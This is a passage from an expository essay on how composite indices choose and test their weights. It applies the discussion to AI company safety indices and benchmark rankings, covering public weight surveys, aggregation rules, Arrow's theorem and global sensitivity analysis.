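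highest possible score = (country's level ÷ leader's level) ÷ minimum share

If a country has 1% of the leader's patents and must draw at least 5% of its score from patents, it can't score above 0.20, however well it does on everything else. In the example above, any minimum share for whistleblower protection would reduce company A's score from 1 to 0. Even a 5% minimum share therefore restricts offsetting far more than a minimum weight in an ordinary average would.

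### What AI companies would choose

If the Future of Life Institute scored companies this way, each company could put all the weight on its strongest domain. A company with the best grade for Information Sharing would tie for first place even if it got an F in every other domain.

The European argument applies poorly to AI companies. A country that puts little effort into patents may be following its citizens' wishes, but a company's weak whistleblowing policy is no reason for the public to care less about whistleblowing. Decancq and Lugo make a similar point about individuals, who may do well in a domain because it is easiest for them, not because they value it most.

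A bad result is more informative than a good one. Meta, which trails Google DeepMind in every domain of the AI Safety Index, would score below 1 with any weights it chose. Used this way, the method tests whether a company can blame the weights for its position, without anyone having to decide which domains matter, but it can't rank the companies that pass.

Minimum shares would make a score of 1 harder to reach, but someone has to set them, and the ranking can depend on the number chosen. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind leads Meta only in risk treatment. If the comparison included only these two companies and had no minimum shares, both would score 1. They would still tie if each of the four dimensions had to supply at least 15% of a company's score. With a minimum of 20%, Google DeepMind could no longer draw enough of its score from risk treatment and would fall to 0.99, while Meta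 would stay at 1. Meta moves ahead when the minimum reaches about 19%.

The scores provide no basis for choosing a minimum weight of 15% over 20%. A builder could take the minimum from experts, as Cherchye and colleagues did, but the lowest weight any expert proposes depends heavily on who is on the panel. If one expert thinks governance is irrelevant, its minimum falls to zero. Decancq and Lugo conclude that such limits expose the method to the charge of paternalism it was meant to escape, because the builder again decides how much everyone must value each domain.

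## Weights chosen by the public

Index developers could ask the public how much each domain matters instead of deciding for them. Most people can easily say whether privacy matters to them, but a weight implies how much privacy they would give up for something else, and few people have had to work that out.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to have people rate the importance of each domain, then divide each rating by the sum of the ratings. The OECD does this in its Better Life Index, an online tool that compares wellbeing across its member countries. A user who rates one topic 10 and the other ten topics 5 gives the first a weight of 10/60, or 16.7%, and each of the others 8.3%. This assumes that a topic rated 10 is exactly twice as important as one rated 5. It also lets people avoid prioritising, because they can rate every topic as important. Rating every topic 10 produces the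 same equal weights as rating every topic 2.

Asking people for a ranking prevents that but doesn't record how much more important they consider one domain than another. Decancq and Lugo describe a household survey in the Maldives that turned rankings of living standards into weights. With three domains, its formula gives 3/6 to the first, 2/6 to the second and 1/6 to the third, even if the person ranking them considered the first two nearly equal and the third worthless.

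People dividing a fixed budget of points have to trade domains off against each other. In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) describe a survey in which readers of three Italian newspapers divided 100 units of public money among 11 domains of wellbeing. Health got the most, followed by education. But people spend money where they think more is needed and would help. A reader who gives nothing to clean water may value it highly but already have a good supply.

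Researchers can also offer people two hypothetical packages and ask which they prefer. If the packages vary at random, they can estimate from many choices how much each ingredient counts. This comes closest to measuring a trade-off rate, provided people can imagine the packages and would choose the same way in real life. A related method, the person trade-off, asks how many people would have to be spared one harm to do as much good as sparing one person a different harm. Rodriguez Takeuchi, in *Incorporating people's values in development*, compares six methods based on hypothetical scenarios, warns that their results may differ, and proposes these two for a pilot.

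Another approach doesn't ask about importance at all. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with life and how they are doing in each domain, then fit an equation:

life satisfaction = a₁ × health + a₂ × income + … + everything else

The coefficients, rescaled to sum to one, become the weights. Decancq and Lugo object that if a single satisfaction score measured wellbeing well enough to set the weights, nobody would need the index. A more basic problem for AI safety is that an engineered pandemic that hasn't happened has no effect on anyone's life satisfaction, so the equation would give protection against it a weight of zero.

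In a deliberative exercise, a small group hears evidence, discusses it and then votes or shares out points. The method assumes that informed opinions are better than first reactions. The results can be misleading if the organisers choose one-sided evidence or a few confident people dominate the discussion. Small groups also give imprecise estimates of public opinion. In a random panel of 40, the share who put privacy first could easily differ from the population's by 15 percentage points.

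Finally, a publisher can let each reader set the weights and publish no ranking of its own. Readers then don't have to accept someone else's values, but they still depend on the publisher's choice of indicators and scales.

### What users of the Better Life Index chose

The OECD launched the Better Life Index in 2011 with 11 topics, which users originally rated from 0 to 5. The OECD's web page *What's the Better Life Index?* gives the answer "That's up to you!" to the question of which country is number one.

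By the end of 2017 the tool had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their weights. Balestra and colleagues found that these users gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Income came ninth and civic engagement last. Men gave income more weight than women did, and people over 55 gave more to health and less to work-life balance than people under 25.

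These users are not a sample of any population. Only 41% were women and only 3% were 65 or older, while nearly a third were between 25 and 34. Balestra and colleagues presume that most were highly educated, and the tool could not detect people who submitted weights twice. The researchers did not correct for age and sex because doing so could make the group less representative. In a country where women are better educated than men, for example, counting women's answers more heavily would further overrepresent educated people.

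The correction would probably have changed little. In an analysis of about 27,000 users, sex, age, world region and national living conditions together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the weight people gave a topic, so two women of the same age in the same country could disagree about as much as any two users. Among some 4,000 people who filled in a longer questionnaire, those who were more satisfied with a topic in their own lives tended to give it more weight, for nine of the 11 topics. The data don't show whether they pursued what they already valued or came to value what they had.

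Once averaged, these varied opinions look almost like equal weights. Koronakos, Smirlis and colleagues, in *Review and Improvements on OECD Better Life Index*, report average weights between 6.6% for civic engagement and 10.4% for health and life satisfaction, where equal weights would be 9.1%. They scored 38 countries twice, once with the weights of each country's own users and once with the worldwide average. Norway came first both times. Australia rose from fifth to joint second, and no other country moved more than one place. Australians had given 12.7% to work-life balance, on which their country does badly, so they ranked it lower than the rest of the world did. (Koronakos and colleagues calculated the topic scores by their own method, so the ranks are not those that a user of the website would see.)

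Individual users could move countries much further. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, found that 16 of the 34 countries then in the index could come first under some set of weights. But when they drew 430 million sets of weights at random, Canada, Australia or Sweden came first 96% of the time. About half of the pairs of countries kept their order whatever the weights. Kasparian and Rolland concluded that users can hardly alter the index's hierarchy of countries.

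That conclusion is slightly too strong. Most sets of 11 independently drawn weights are fairly even, and few resemble the weights of a person who cares mainly about one topic. Such a person might well put one of the other 13 countries first. The rating scale also restricted what users could express. With whole numbers from 0 to 5, only ten countries could come first, and Japan, which could come first with finely tuned weights, could rank no higher than twelfth.

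The effect of a user's weights also depended on how the OECD scaled each indicator, with the worst country getting a 0 and the best a 10. Mexico got a 0 for leisure time, though its people had only about two hours a week less than those in the best countries. A user who gave work-life balance a high rating was treating those two hours as the difference between the worst and the best possible result, probably without knowing it.

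### A simulated vote in Flanders

Averages like those from the Better Life Index can make equal weights look popular. Another way to judge a set of weights is to count how many people agree with it. In *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011) did this with a 2010 survey of 1,552 people in Flanders, in northern Belgium. Respondents rated the importance of nine dimensions of life, including health, education, work and personal relationships, from 1 to 10, and reported how well they were doing in each.

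Decancq and colleagues calculated nine sets of weights from the survey, including equal weights, principal components, frequency weights and four sets inferred from satisfaction with life or with one's opportunities. They then simulated a vote, measuring a respondent's support for a set of weights as the share of the 36 pairs of dimensions whose order in that set matched how the respondent ranked them. Average support ranged from 24% for equal weights to 40% for a set inferred from satisfaction with opportunities. Decancq and colleagues concluded that any common set of weights is quite paternalistic, and that equal weights are the worst.

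The second conclusion depends on how ties are counted. Equal weights tie every pair of dimensions, so they agree with a respondent only on pairs that the respondent rated the same. Their 24% agreement is therefore the share of pairs that respondents rated the same. A set of weights without ties can agree with respondents only on the other 76%. A random order of the nine dimensions would agree on half of those, on average, or 38% of all pairs. The winning weights agreed on 40%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

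The count also ignores how far a respondent's weights are from equal weights. A respondent who would give health 12% and education 10% counts as disagreeing with equal weights just as much as one who would give health everything. If the median ratings are treated as quantities, as in the Better Life Index, health gets 13% and education 9%, compared with 11% under equal weights. So the same survey can show that equal weights are the least popular choice or that they are nearly right. Decancq and colleagues chose the count because a rating of 8 may mean different things to different people. That is a good reason to distrust the quantities, but it doesn't make the order of two nearly equal ratings important.

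The survey offers firmer evidence against inferring weights from life satisfaction. Respondents rated health the most important dimension by a clear margin, with a median of 9. In the equation for life satisfaction, health got a weight of only 7%, which fell to zero when the researchers controlled for age, sex, nationality and personality. Work, reaching one's goals and relationships each got more than 20%. People may adapt to poor health, or take good health for granted, and still consider health important.

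The choice of weights affected who counted as worst-off. Under at least one of the nine sets of weights, 13.7% of the population did, but only 1.2% did under all nine.

### Choosing between packages

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012; final version 2014), the most ambitious of these studies, estimated how Americans would trade some aspects of wellbeing for others. The researchers drew 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics so that the weights wouldn't depend on a short list of their own choosing. Their main analysis covers 4,608 people, whom a survey firm recruited online to resemble the adult population.

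Each person saw 30 pairs of options and said which option in each pair they preferred and how strongly. One option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "somewhat higher" on financial security, with everything else the same. The options differed on two, three, four or six aspects, and a computer randomly chose those aspects and the size of the differences. The researchers could then estimate how much each aspect influenced people's choices.

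The wellbeing of oneself and one's family had the largest effect, 0.46, which means that switching it from strongly favouring one option to strongly favouring the other moved the average answer by 46% of the response scale. Being a good person and living by one's values scored 0.40, and not feeling anxious scored 0.13. Power over other people, social status and having a higher income than others ranked lowest, with effects close to zero or negative. Because much other research suggests that people care about status, Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents expressed the preferences they would like to have. They argue that such preferences may be a better guide to welfare than behaviour is, and that relying on them is still better than relying on experts' opinions.

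In some of the pairs, respondents voted on national policies that would affect everyone instead of making a personal choice. The two sets of weights were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.81, but some aspects ranked much higher in the policy votes. Freedom from being deceived rose from 23rd to fifth, and freedom from emotional abuse from 68th to 16th. Freedom from corruption and injustice, which appeared only in the policy votes, had the largest effect in them. A survey for an AI safety index would probably find the same difference. People might put more weight on deception when asked what AI companies should have to prevent than when asked which chatbot they would rather use, and the policy question seems closer to what a safety index is for.

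The method's main weakness is vagueness. "Much higher" health could mean a cured cold or a cured cancer, so the results don't give a price for a year of life like the one Ravallion calculated for the HDI. A version for AI would need concrete amounts, such as 1,000 leaked medical records or a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic, but people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

### Three voters and three domains

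Once people have given their weights, someone has to combine them. Suppose three voters each divide 100 points among the three domains of an AI safety index (loss of control, privacy and weapons).

| | Loss of control | Privacy | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Voter 2 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Median | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Median, rescaled to 100 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

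Loss of control ranks first by the mean, and privacy ranks first by the median. If the voters compare the domains in pairs, weapons beats both loss of control (voters 1 and 3) and privacy (voters 1 and 2) by two votes to one. Privacy also beats loss of control, so majority voting ranks the domains in the opposite order to the mean.

The mean reflects how strongly people feel, so voter 2's 85 points lift loss of control to the top. Voters can also gain influence over the mean by exaggerating. If voter 2 gave loss of control all 100 points, its mean would rise to 45, but the medians would stay the same. Majority voting does not reflect strength of feeling and produces only a ranking, which the builder must still convert into numbers.

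Averaging the weights can also produce a ranking that most voters reject. Suppose two companies have the same grade for weapons, but the first scores two points higher on loss of control and the second scores two points higher on privacy. The first company ranks higher under the mean weights, but the second ranks higher under the weights of voters 1 and 3, who both give privacy more weight than loss of control. A publisher could avoid this by ranking the companies by each voter's weights and then combining the rankings instead of the weights.

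Majority voting can fail to combine individual rankings into a single order, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If one voter ranks three companies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no company comes first.

Arrow's theorem generalises the problem. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete, consistent group ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

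- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, not on where they put C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The theorem applies to rankings, so it doesn't show that every way for a group to choose weights is arbitrary. Averaging points avoids the problem because points record amounts. But averaging assumes that a point from one person means the same as a point from another, which giving everyone 100 points does not guarantee. Someone terrified of every AI risk gets the same 100 points as someone mildly concerned about one of them. Majority voting also avoids cycles when people's disagreements are orderly enough, for example if the domains run from present harms to distant ones and everyone prefers domains closer to their favourite.

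A publisher can also give up the second condition. Decancq and colleagues based their simulated vote on the Kemeny-Young method, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. The method always finds at least one best ranking, but adding a domain can reverse the order of two others. That seems tolerable for an AI safety index, as long as the publisher fixes the domains before anyone votes.

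### Whether those affected should decide

The case for letting the public choose the weights is that weights involve value judgements, on which experts have no special authority. The people who would suffer the harms have a better claim to compare them. This is a strong argument for asking the public about harms. Asking them to weight 37 indicators, however, would mix their values with forecasts that they have little basis for making.

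Volunteers don't represent everyone affected well. If an AI safety index invited readers to submit weights, most responses would come from people already interested in AI safety, and adjusting for age and sex wouldn't correct for that. A random sample of 1,000 people would be better evidence of public opinion than 130,000 volunteers. A publisher can remove much of the bias by choosing people at random and paying them to take part, though some will still refuse.

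People's ignorance of unfamiliar risks is harder to deal with. Few people have thought about what it would mean to lose control of an AI system, and they may answer a survey based on whatever film or headline comes to mind. Index designers can address this by leaving the probabilities to experts and describing the outcomes in plain terms, or by giving participants time and evidence in a deliberative group. Neither approach makes participants perfectly informed. But specialists also disagree widely about these risks, so the public's lack of expertise is a reason to ask people fewer technical questions rather than exclude them.

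Foreigners and future generations would also bear the consequences of unsafe AI. A publisher can survey people in many countries, though it must then decide whether India's responses should count for more than Belgium's, and it cannot survey people who have not been born. One reply is that voters do consider other people, and the Better Life Index offers weak evidence of this. Its users over 55 gave the environment 1.2 percentage points more weight than users under 25, although they will live with it for less time. However, the index measures the environment by local air and water quality, which older people may value for their own health.

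A publisher could instead reserve a minimum weight for harms that would fall on future people, such as extinction. Somebody would have to choose that minimum on their behalf, so some paternalism seems unavoidable. Letting the public choose the weights therefore settles whose values should count only among people who can take part.

### What the public worries about in AI

Surveys show some of what the public would want from an AI safety index. In the Pew Research Center's April 2025 comparison of experts and the public, 66% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 57% about AI weakening the connections between people, and 56% about job losses. These percentages can't serve as weights, because Pew asked about each concern separately and respondents didn't have to make trade-offs between them.

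In another survey that year, Pew asked people who considered AI's risks to society high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. None of the six domains of the AI Safety Index is about jobs, human skills or relationships. Public input might therefore change which domains the index includes before it changed the weights of the existing ones. A publisher could reasonably argue that job losses are a social problem, not a safety problem, but it should state that position openly, because a survey limited to the existing domains would hide the disagreement.

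In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, and kept the rules that found support across the groups. Anthropic then trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in these rules overlapped with those in the company's own list.

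This process is better for choosing what an index should include than for choosing its weights. Participants could approve one rule about privacy and another about preventing harm without deciding how much of one to sacrifice for the other. Selecting for broad agreement also leaves out the questions that divide people, which are the ones where weights matter most.

None of the five AI indices compared at the start takes its weights from a public survey or vote. Gray Swan's tracker comes closest to letting readers set the weights, but its benchmarks use different scales and some models lack results on some of them, so readers would have to do a lot of work before choosing weights.

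The AI Safety Index would be easier to adapt. Its six domain grades are already on one scale, so the institute could put a slider next to each. The experience of the Better Life Index suggests also showing readers what each setting implies, for example that one grade point in existential safety now makes up for three in information sharing, because otherwise they would be rating how important each subject sounds.

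## How sensitivity analysis tests a ranking

A slider shows the ranking under one set of weights at a time. An index builder can also have a computer try thousands of sets, along with different aggregation rules and ways of normalising the scores, and record how the ranking changes. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary. It might show that a company ranks anywhere from third to seventh. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation. It might show that most of it comes from the weights and almost none from the normalisation. Builders usually do both, and many people call the whole exercise sensitivity analysis.

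### Changing one choice at a time

The simplest test is to change one choice in the published index, see whether the ranking changes, and undo the change before trying the next. This can miss changes in the ranking that appear only when choices are combined. Suppose a specialist company scores 90 for outside testing and 40 for whistleblower protection, while an all-rounder scores 58 for both. The published index takes an arithmetic mean with equal weights, which puts the specialist ahead, 65 to 58. One critic would give whistleblower protection 60% of the weight, and another would use a geometric mean. Either change alone leaves the specialist ahead, 60 to 58, but making both lowers its score to about 55 and puts the all-rounder first.

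| Weights (testing / whistleblowing) | Kind of mean | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Arithmetic | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| 40 / 60 | Arithmetic | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| 50 / 50 | Geometric | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| 40 / 60 | Geometric | 55.3 | 58.0 |

A builder who changed one thing at a time would calculate only the first three rows and conclude that the specialist always ranks first. But making both critics' changes together would put the all-rounder first.

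As the number of choices grows, a one-at-a-time test covers a smaller share of the possible versions of the index. With six choices that each have two options, there are 64 possible versions, and the test covers seven of them.

### A global analysis, step by step

Global sensitivity analysis changes all the choices together. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed it for composite indices in 2005, and *Ratings and Rankings* describes their approach as tracing how every source of uncertainty in an index's construction carries through to the result. For an index of AI companies, the steps would look like this:

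1. List every choice that a reasonable builder could have made differently, such as the weights, the aggregation rule, the conversion of letter grades into numbers, the treatment of unanswered survey questions and the selection of reviewers.
2. Give each choice a range of options and decide how likely each option should be. For example, the parameter β, which controls offsetting, might take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability.
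3. Draw one option at random for every choice, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Recalculate all the scores and ranks for each draw.
5. Report how far each company's rank varies, for instance by giving the range that contains the middle 90% of its simulated ranks.
6. Divide the variance of the results among the choices that caused it.

Weights complicate the second and third steps. The usual way of dividing the variance among choices assumes that they are independent, but weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers others. A builder can solve this by treating a whole set of weights as one choice, for example by picking an expert at random and using all of that expert's weights.

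### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the result of interest, such as one company's rank, and let X₁ to Xₖ be the builder's choices. The first-order index of choice Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

To find the numerator, one fixes Xᵢ at each of its options in turn, averages Y over all the other choices each time, and takes the variance of those averages. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on Xᵢ.

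The total-effect index is

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on everything except Xᵢ. It includes the effects that Xᵢ has only in combination with other choices.

In the example above, suppose the four versions of the index are equally likely and Y is the specialist's rank. The ranks are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the variance is 0.1875. The average rank is 1 with equal weights and 1.5 with the 40/60 weights. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index of the weights is one third. The first-order index of the kind of mean is also one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between them, which the one-at-a-time test missed. Each choice has a total-effect index of two thirds, and these add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

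A high first-order index shows that a disagreement is worth settling, because settling it would make the ranking much more certain. But a choice with a low first-order index can still affect the ranking. For example, if a geometric mean raised a company by two places under one set of weights and lowered it by two under another, equally likely set, the effects could cancel out on average and give the choice of mean a first-order index of zero. A builder can therefore safely ignore a choice only when its total-effect index is close to zero.

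The answer also depends on what Y is. If Y is the specialist's lead in points (7, 2, 2 and −2.7) instead of its rank, each choice explains almost exactly half of the variance, and the interaction explains less than 0.1%. The effects of the two changes on the lead almost add up, but the rank doesn't change until the lead falls below zero. Since most readers look at the ranks, builders should analyse ranks as well as scores.

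To estimate the total-effect index, analysts take each draw, redraw only Xᵢ and recalculate Y. Half the average squared change in Y estimates the index's numerator. A common design needs N(k + 2) calculations of Y for N initial draws and k choices, so 1,000 draws and six choices need 8,000. An ordinary laptop can do this for nine companies in seconds.

The first-order index has the same formula as a domain's influence, but it uses variance across the assumptions the builder could make instead of variance across the ranked companies or countries. A domain that correlates strongly with the others can therefore have a lot of influence even if changing its weight moves few ranks.

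### Tests of development indices

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola tested their method on the Technology Achievement Index, a good candidate because experts had disagreed widely about its weights. Before 2005, Saisana and Tarantola had already advised index builders to publish values with confidence bounds, so that nobody would base a policy on a ranking that a small change could overturn.

Some publishers now do this with the help of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which audits other organisations' indices. One is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), whose *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) ranks economies on 78 indicators grouped into seven pillars. The JRC varied the estimates for missing data, the weights, and how far the aggregation formula lets high scores offset low ones. Every economy's published rank fell within the range containing 90% of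 its simulated ranks, and WIPO publishes these ranges alongside its rankings.

Checking that a published rank falls inside the interval of simulated ranks is a fairly weak test. An index would have to be quite unusual to fail, since the published version is normally close to the middle of the alternatives that the auditors try. The width of the intervals is more informative. An economy ranked 20th would pass if its simulated ranks ran from 12th to 31st, but the difference between 20th and 15th would then mean little.

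In its audit of the 2024 European Skills Index, the JRC also found that changing the aggregation method, the estimates for missing data or the pillar weights made little difference to the ranks, with very few exceptions. The auditors still singled out countries with close scores for special attention.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index poses a harder problem because its weights affect who counts as poor as well as how countries compare. Suppose standard of living had half the weight, and health and education a quarter each. A household that has lost a child and has a malnourished member would see its deprivation score drop from 33% to 25% and would no longer count as poor. The score of a household without electricity, clean water, sanitation and clean cooking fuel would rise from 22% to 33%, just enough to count.

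*Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures* (2012) derives conditions under which one population is poorer than another whatever the parameters of the index. The results apply to most such indices, including the Alkire-Foster family, to which the Multidimensional Poverty Index belongs. With only two deprivations, such as lacking electricity and lacking schooling, any weights and poverty line define the poor in one of four ways: people without electricity, people without schooling, people who lack at least one, or people who lack both. If country A has a smaller share of people in all four groups than country B, then no choice of weights and poverty line can make A the poorer country. With ten deprivations there are many more groups to compare, so fewer pairs of countries will meet this condition.

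### What any weights at all can do

A builder can also test a ranking without using probabilities, by finding which positions are possible. *Analysis of data from the Places Rated Almanac* (1987), by Richard Becker and colleagues, studied 329 American metropolitan areas using nine composite variables from a popular guide to places to live. With suitable weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, as Decancq and Lugo report. These groups share 59 areas, so only 104 of the 329 could come neither first nor last.

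These figures are a strong reason not to treat the guide's own ranking as a fact about American cities. But they count an area as a possible winner even if it wins only when one variable has nearly all the weight. In the Better Life Index, 16 of 34 countries could come first, but the same three shared first place in 96% of random draws. Either number alone is misleading, because the first makes the ranking look arbitrary and the second makes it look more settled than it is. Statistics Sweden and others have drawn many random sets of weights and published how often each country comes first, second and so on.

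### Ranking only where the weights agree

The economists Amartya Sen and James Foster argued that people can often agree on a comparison without agreeing on exact weights. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) turned this idea into a test that ranks one country above another only if every acceptable set of weights gives that order.

There is a simple way to measure how robust a pair is. Start with the published weights, and let a critic take away a fraction of the total and reassign it in any way they like. If the higher-ranked company leads by d points under the published weights, and the other company's biggest lead in any single domain is L points, the critic will put the whole fraction on that domain. Under an arithmetic mean, the order holds as long as the fraction is no more than

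d / (d + L)

In SaferAI's ratings, Meta's average over the four dimensions is 0.75 points above Google DeepMind's, while Google DeepMind's biggest lead is 7 points, in risk treatment. The order therefore holds as long as critics reassign no more than 0.75/7.75, or just under 10%, of the weight. In the example of the specialist and the all-rounder, the limit is 7/25, or 28%. Publishers could easily print this limit beside each pair of adjacent companies in a ranking, and it would be more informative than a second decimal place in the scores.

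Seth and McGillivray instead assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum for each weight. They count a country's improvement on the Human Development Index over time as robust if it holds for all weights within those limits. If each of three domains must have at least a quarter of the weight, none can have more than half. Because an arithmetic mean is linear in the weights, one needs to check only the three extreme cases in which one domain has half the weight and the others a quarter each. If a country's health score rises by 0.04 and its education score by 0.02 while its income score falls by 0.05, its index rises by 0.003 with equal weights. The index also rises if health or education has half the weight, but it falls by 0.010 if income has half, so the improvement isn't robust.

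If every possible set of weights is acceptable, the only pairs with a fixed order are those in which one side dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. That order also holds under any aggregation rule in which a higher domain score never lowers the total, so arithmetic and geometric means rank such a pair the same way.

Dominance is rare in indices with many unrelated domains. If scores in m domains are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one member of a pair dominates the other is 2/2ᵐ. That is 50% for two domains, 25% for three, 3% for six and 0.4% for nine. Positive correlation raises these figures. With two domains, the share of pairs with a dominant member is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the domains, so 80% of pairs have a dominant member when τ is 0.6.

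If a ranking never depended on the weights, every domain would put the countries in the same order, and the builder could get the same ranking from one domain and drop the rest. *Composite Indices*, by Foster and colleagues, examines this connection between agreement among domains and sensitivity to weights in the Human Development Index, the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index, and discusses what it implies about redundancy. Including domains that add information makes a ranking somewhat sensitive to the weights, so a publisher who reports no sensitivity may have measured the same thing several times.

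### The middle of AI safety rankings

Researchers who study AI safety benchmarks have mostly tested choices made before the weights are set, such as which requests to give a model and how to decide whether its answers are unsafe. The uncertainty from these choices carries over into any index of models that combines the benchmarks.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated each of five benchmarks into a set of harmful requests and a scorer, which is an AI model with instructions for judging the answers. All five benchmarks derive their categories of harm from major AI providers' usage policies. The researchers tested 13 open models with all 25 combinations of requests and scorers, so they could detect interactions that they would miss by changing only one part at a time.

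One scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's requests as unsafe, while another marked 12% of those answers as unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the requests changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the comparison as suggestive because their sample is small.

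The comparison of rankings excluded the scorer that marked nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to remove their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. Models in between moved much more. One adapted for finance spanned nine positions, and one adapted for medicine six.

This pattern comes partly from how ranks work. The safest model can only move down, and scores are often closest together in the middle, where a small change moves a model past several others. The instability still matters in practice because a company choosing between two ordinary models might rely on the ranking, whereas few people need a benchmark to know that a model stripped of its safeguards is dangerous.

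The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A ranking weighted for a reader who cares mostly about privacy would therefore depend more on the publisher's choice of benchmark than one weighted for a reader who cares mostly about fraud.

The wording of a scorer's instructions can change a model's score. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 requests from the benchmark HarmBench and had one AI model judge them with 12 versions of its instructions. Although all the versions defined harm in the same way, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that difference appeared between versions that differed only in phrasing.

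In this study the ranking was clearly stable only at the unsafe end, where DeepSeek V3 came out as the least safe model under all 12 versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate of harmful answers than GLM-5 under nine versions, a higher rate under two, and the same rate under one. Zhang also describes the safest model, MiniMax M2, as stable. That is harder to accept, because when Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 differed between versions in about half of the samples.

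Zhang did not have people check the answers, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. But it suggests that a publisher who tests only the weights may overlook a larger source of uncertainty. In the earlier example, the cautious model ranked above the obliging one when refusals had more than 71% of the weight. If a stricter scorer cut the obliging model's refusal rate from 85% to 75% and left the cautious model's unchanged, that threshold would fall to 56%. Four of Zhang's six models had swings larger than 10 points.

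### Benchmarks that test their own weights

Some builders of AI benchmarks recalculate their rankings with other weights. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) scores seven AI models on running a simulated clothing shop, with weights of 70% for business results, 20% for reliability and 10% for regular attendance. When the researchers changed the weights to 50/40/10, and then counted business results alone, the top four models and the bottom one kept their places.

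Their component scores support a stronger conclusion than those two alternatives do. All seven models have perfect attendance, and business results and reliability rank them in the same order, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol trade places. One model therefore dominates the other in 20 of the 21 pairs, and no choice of weights could reverse the order within those pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini once reliability has more than about half the weight of business results. Checking for dominance takes a few minutes and doesn't require deciding which alternatives to try.

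Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) ran a larger test in *ABAQUS*, which scores 8,168 languages on how well AI language technology can serve them. The scores cover six dimensions, including the text and AI models available in each language. They multiplied each weight by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and repeated this 1,000 times. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original, and 19 of the top 20 languages typically stayed in the top 20.

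Despite the high correlation, ranks varied a lot further down. The middle 90% of simulated ranks spanned 292 places for a typical language scoring between 20 and 50, compared with only 17 for one scoring above 50. With equal weights, the languages that had scored between 10 and 20 mostly lost their original order (a correlation of 0.22). Massoud and Ahmadi therefore advise readers to treat individual ranks below a score of 50 as indicative. Reporting stability separately for different parts of the ranking, as they do, is much more useful than reporting a single correlation.

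Both tests keep the aggregation rule and the normalisation fixed, so neither is a global analysis. These two benchmarks also do not measure safety. Outsiders can vary the AI Safety Index's domain weights and aggregation rule, but only the Future of Life Institute could test how much the result depends on who the reviewers are, because it holds their individual grades.

### The choice of range

A sensitivity analysis still requires a value judgement about weights, because someone has to decide which ones to try, and that decision can determine the verdict. Reassigning 5% of the weight can't overturn Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but reassigning 20% can. A publisher can make its ranking look solid by testing a narrow range, and a company that dislikes its place can demand a wide one. Seth and McGillivray call the agreement on minimum and maximum weights their main normative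 assumption. The methods for choosing weights can also help to set the range. For example, a publisher could test the weights chosen by each expert on a panel, or by a random sample of the public, instead of varying each weight by an arbitrary 25% either way.

The probabilities are also judgements. A 90% interval from a simulation describes the scenarios the analyst chose to include, although it looks like the margin of error in an opinion poll. If an analyst makes geometric means twice as likely as arithmetic ones, the interval can shift without any new information about the companies. A harm the index leaves out has zero weight in every draw unless the analyst adds data on it.

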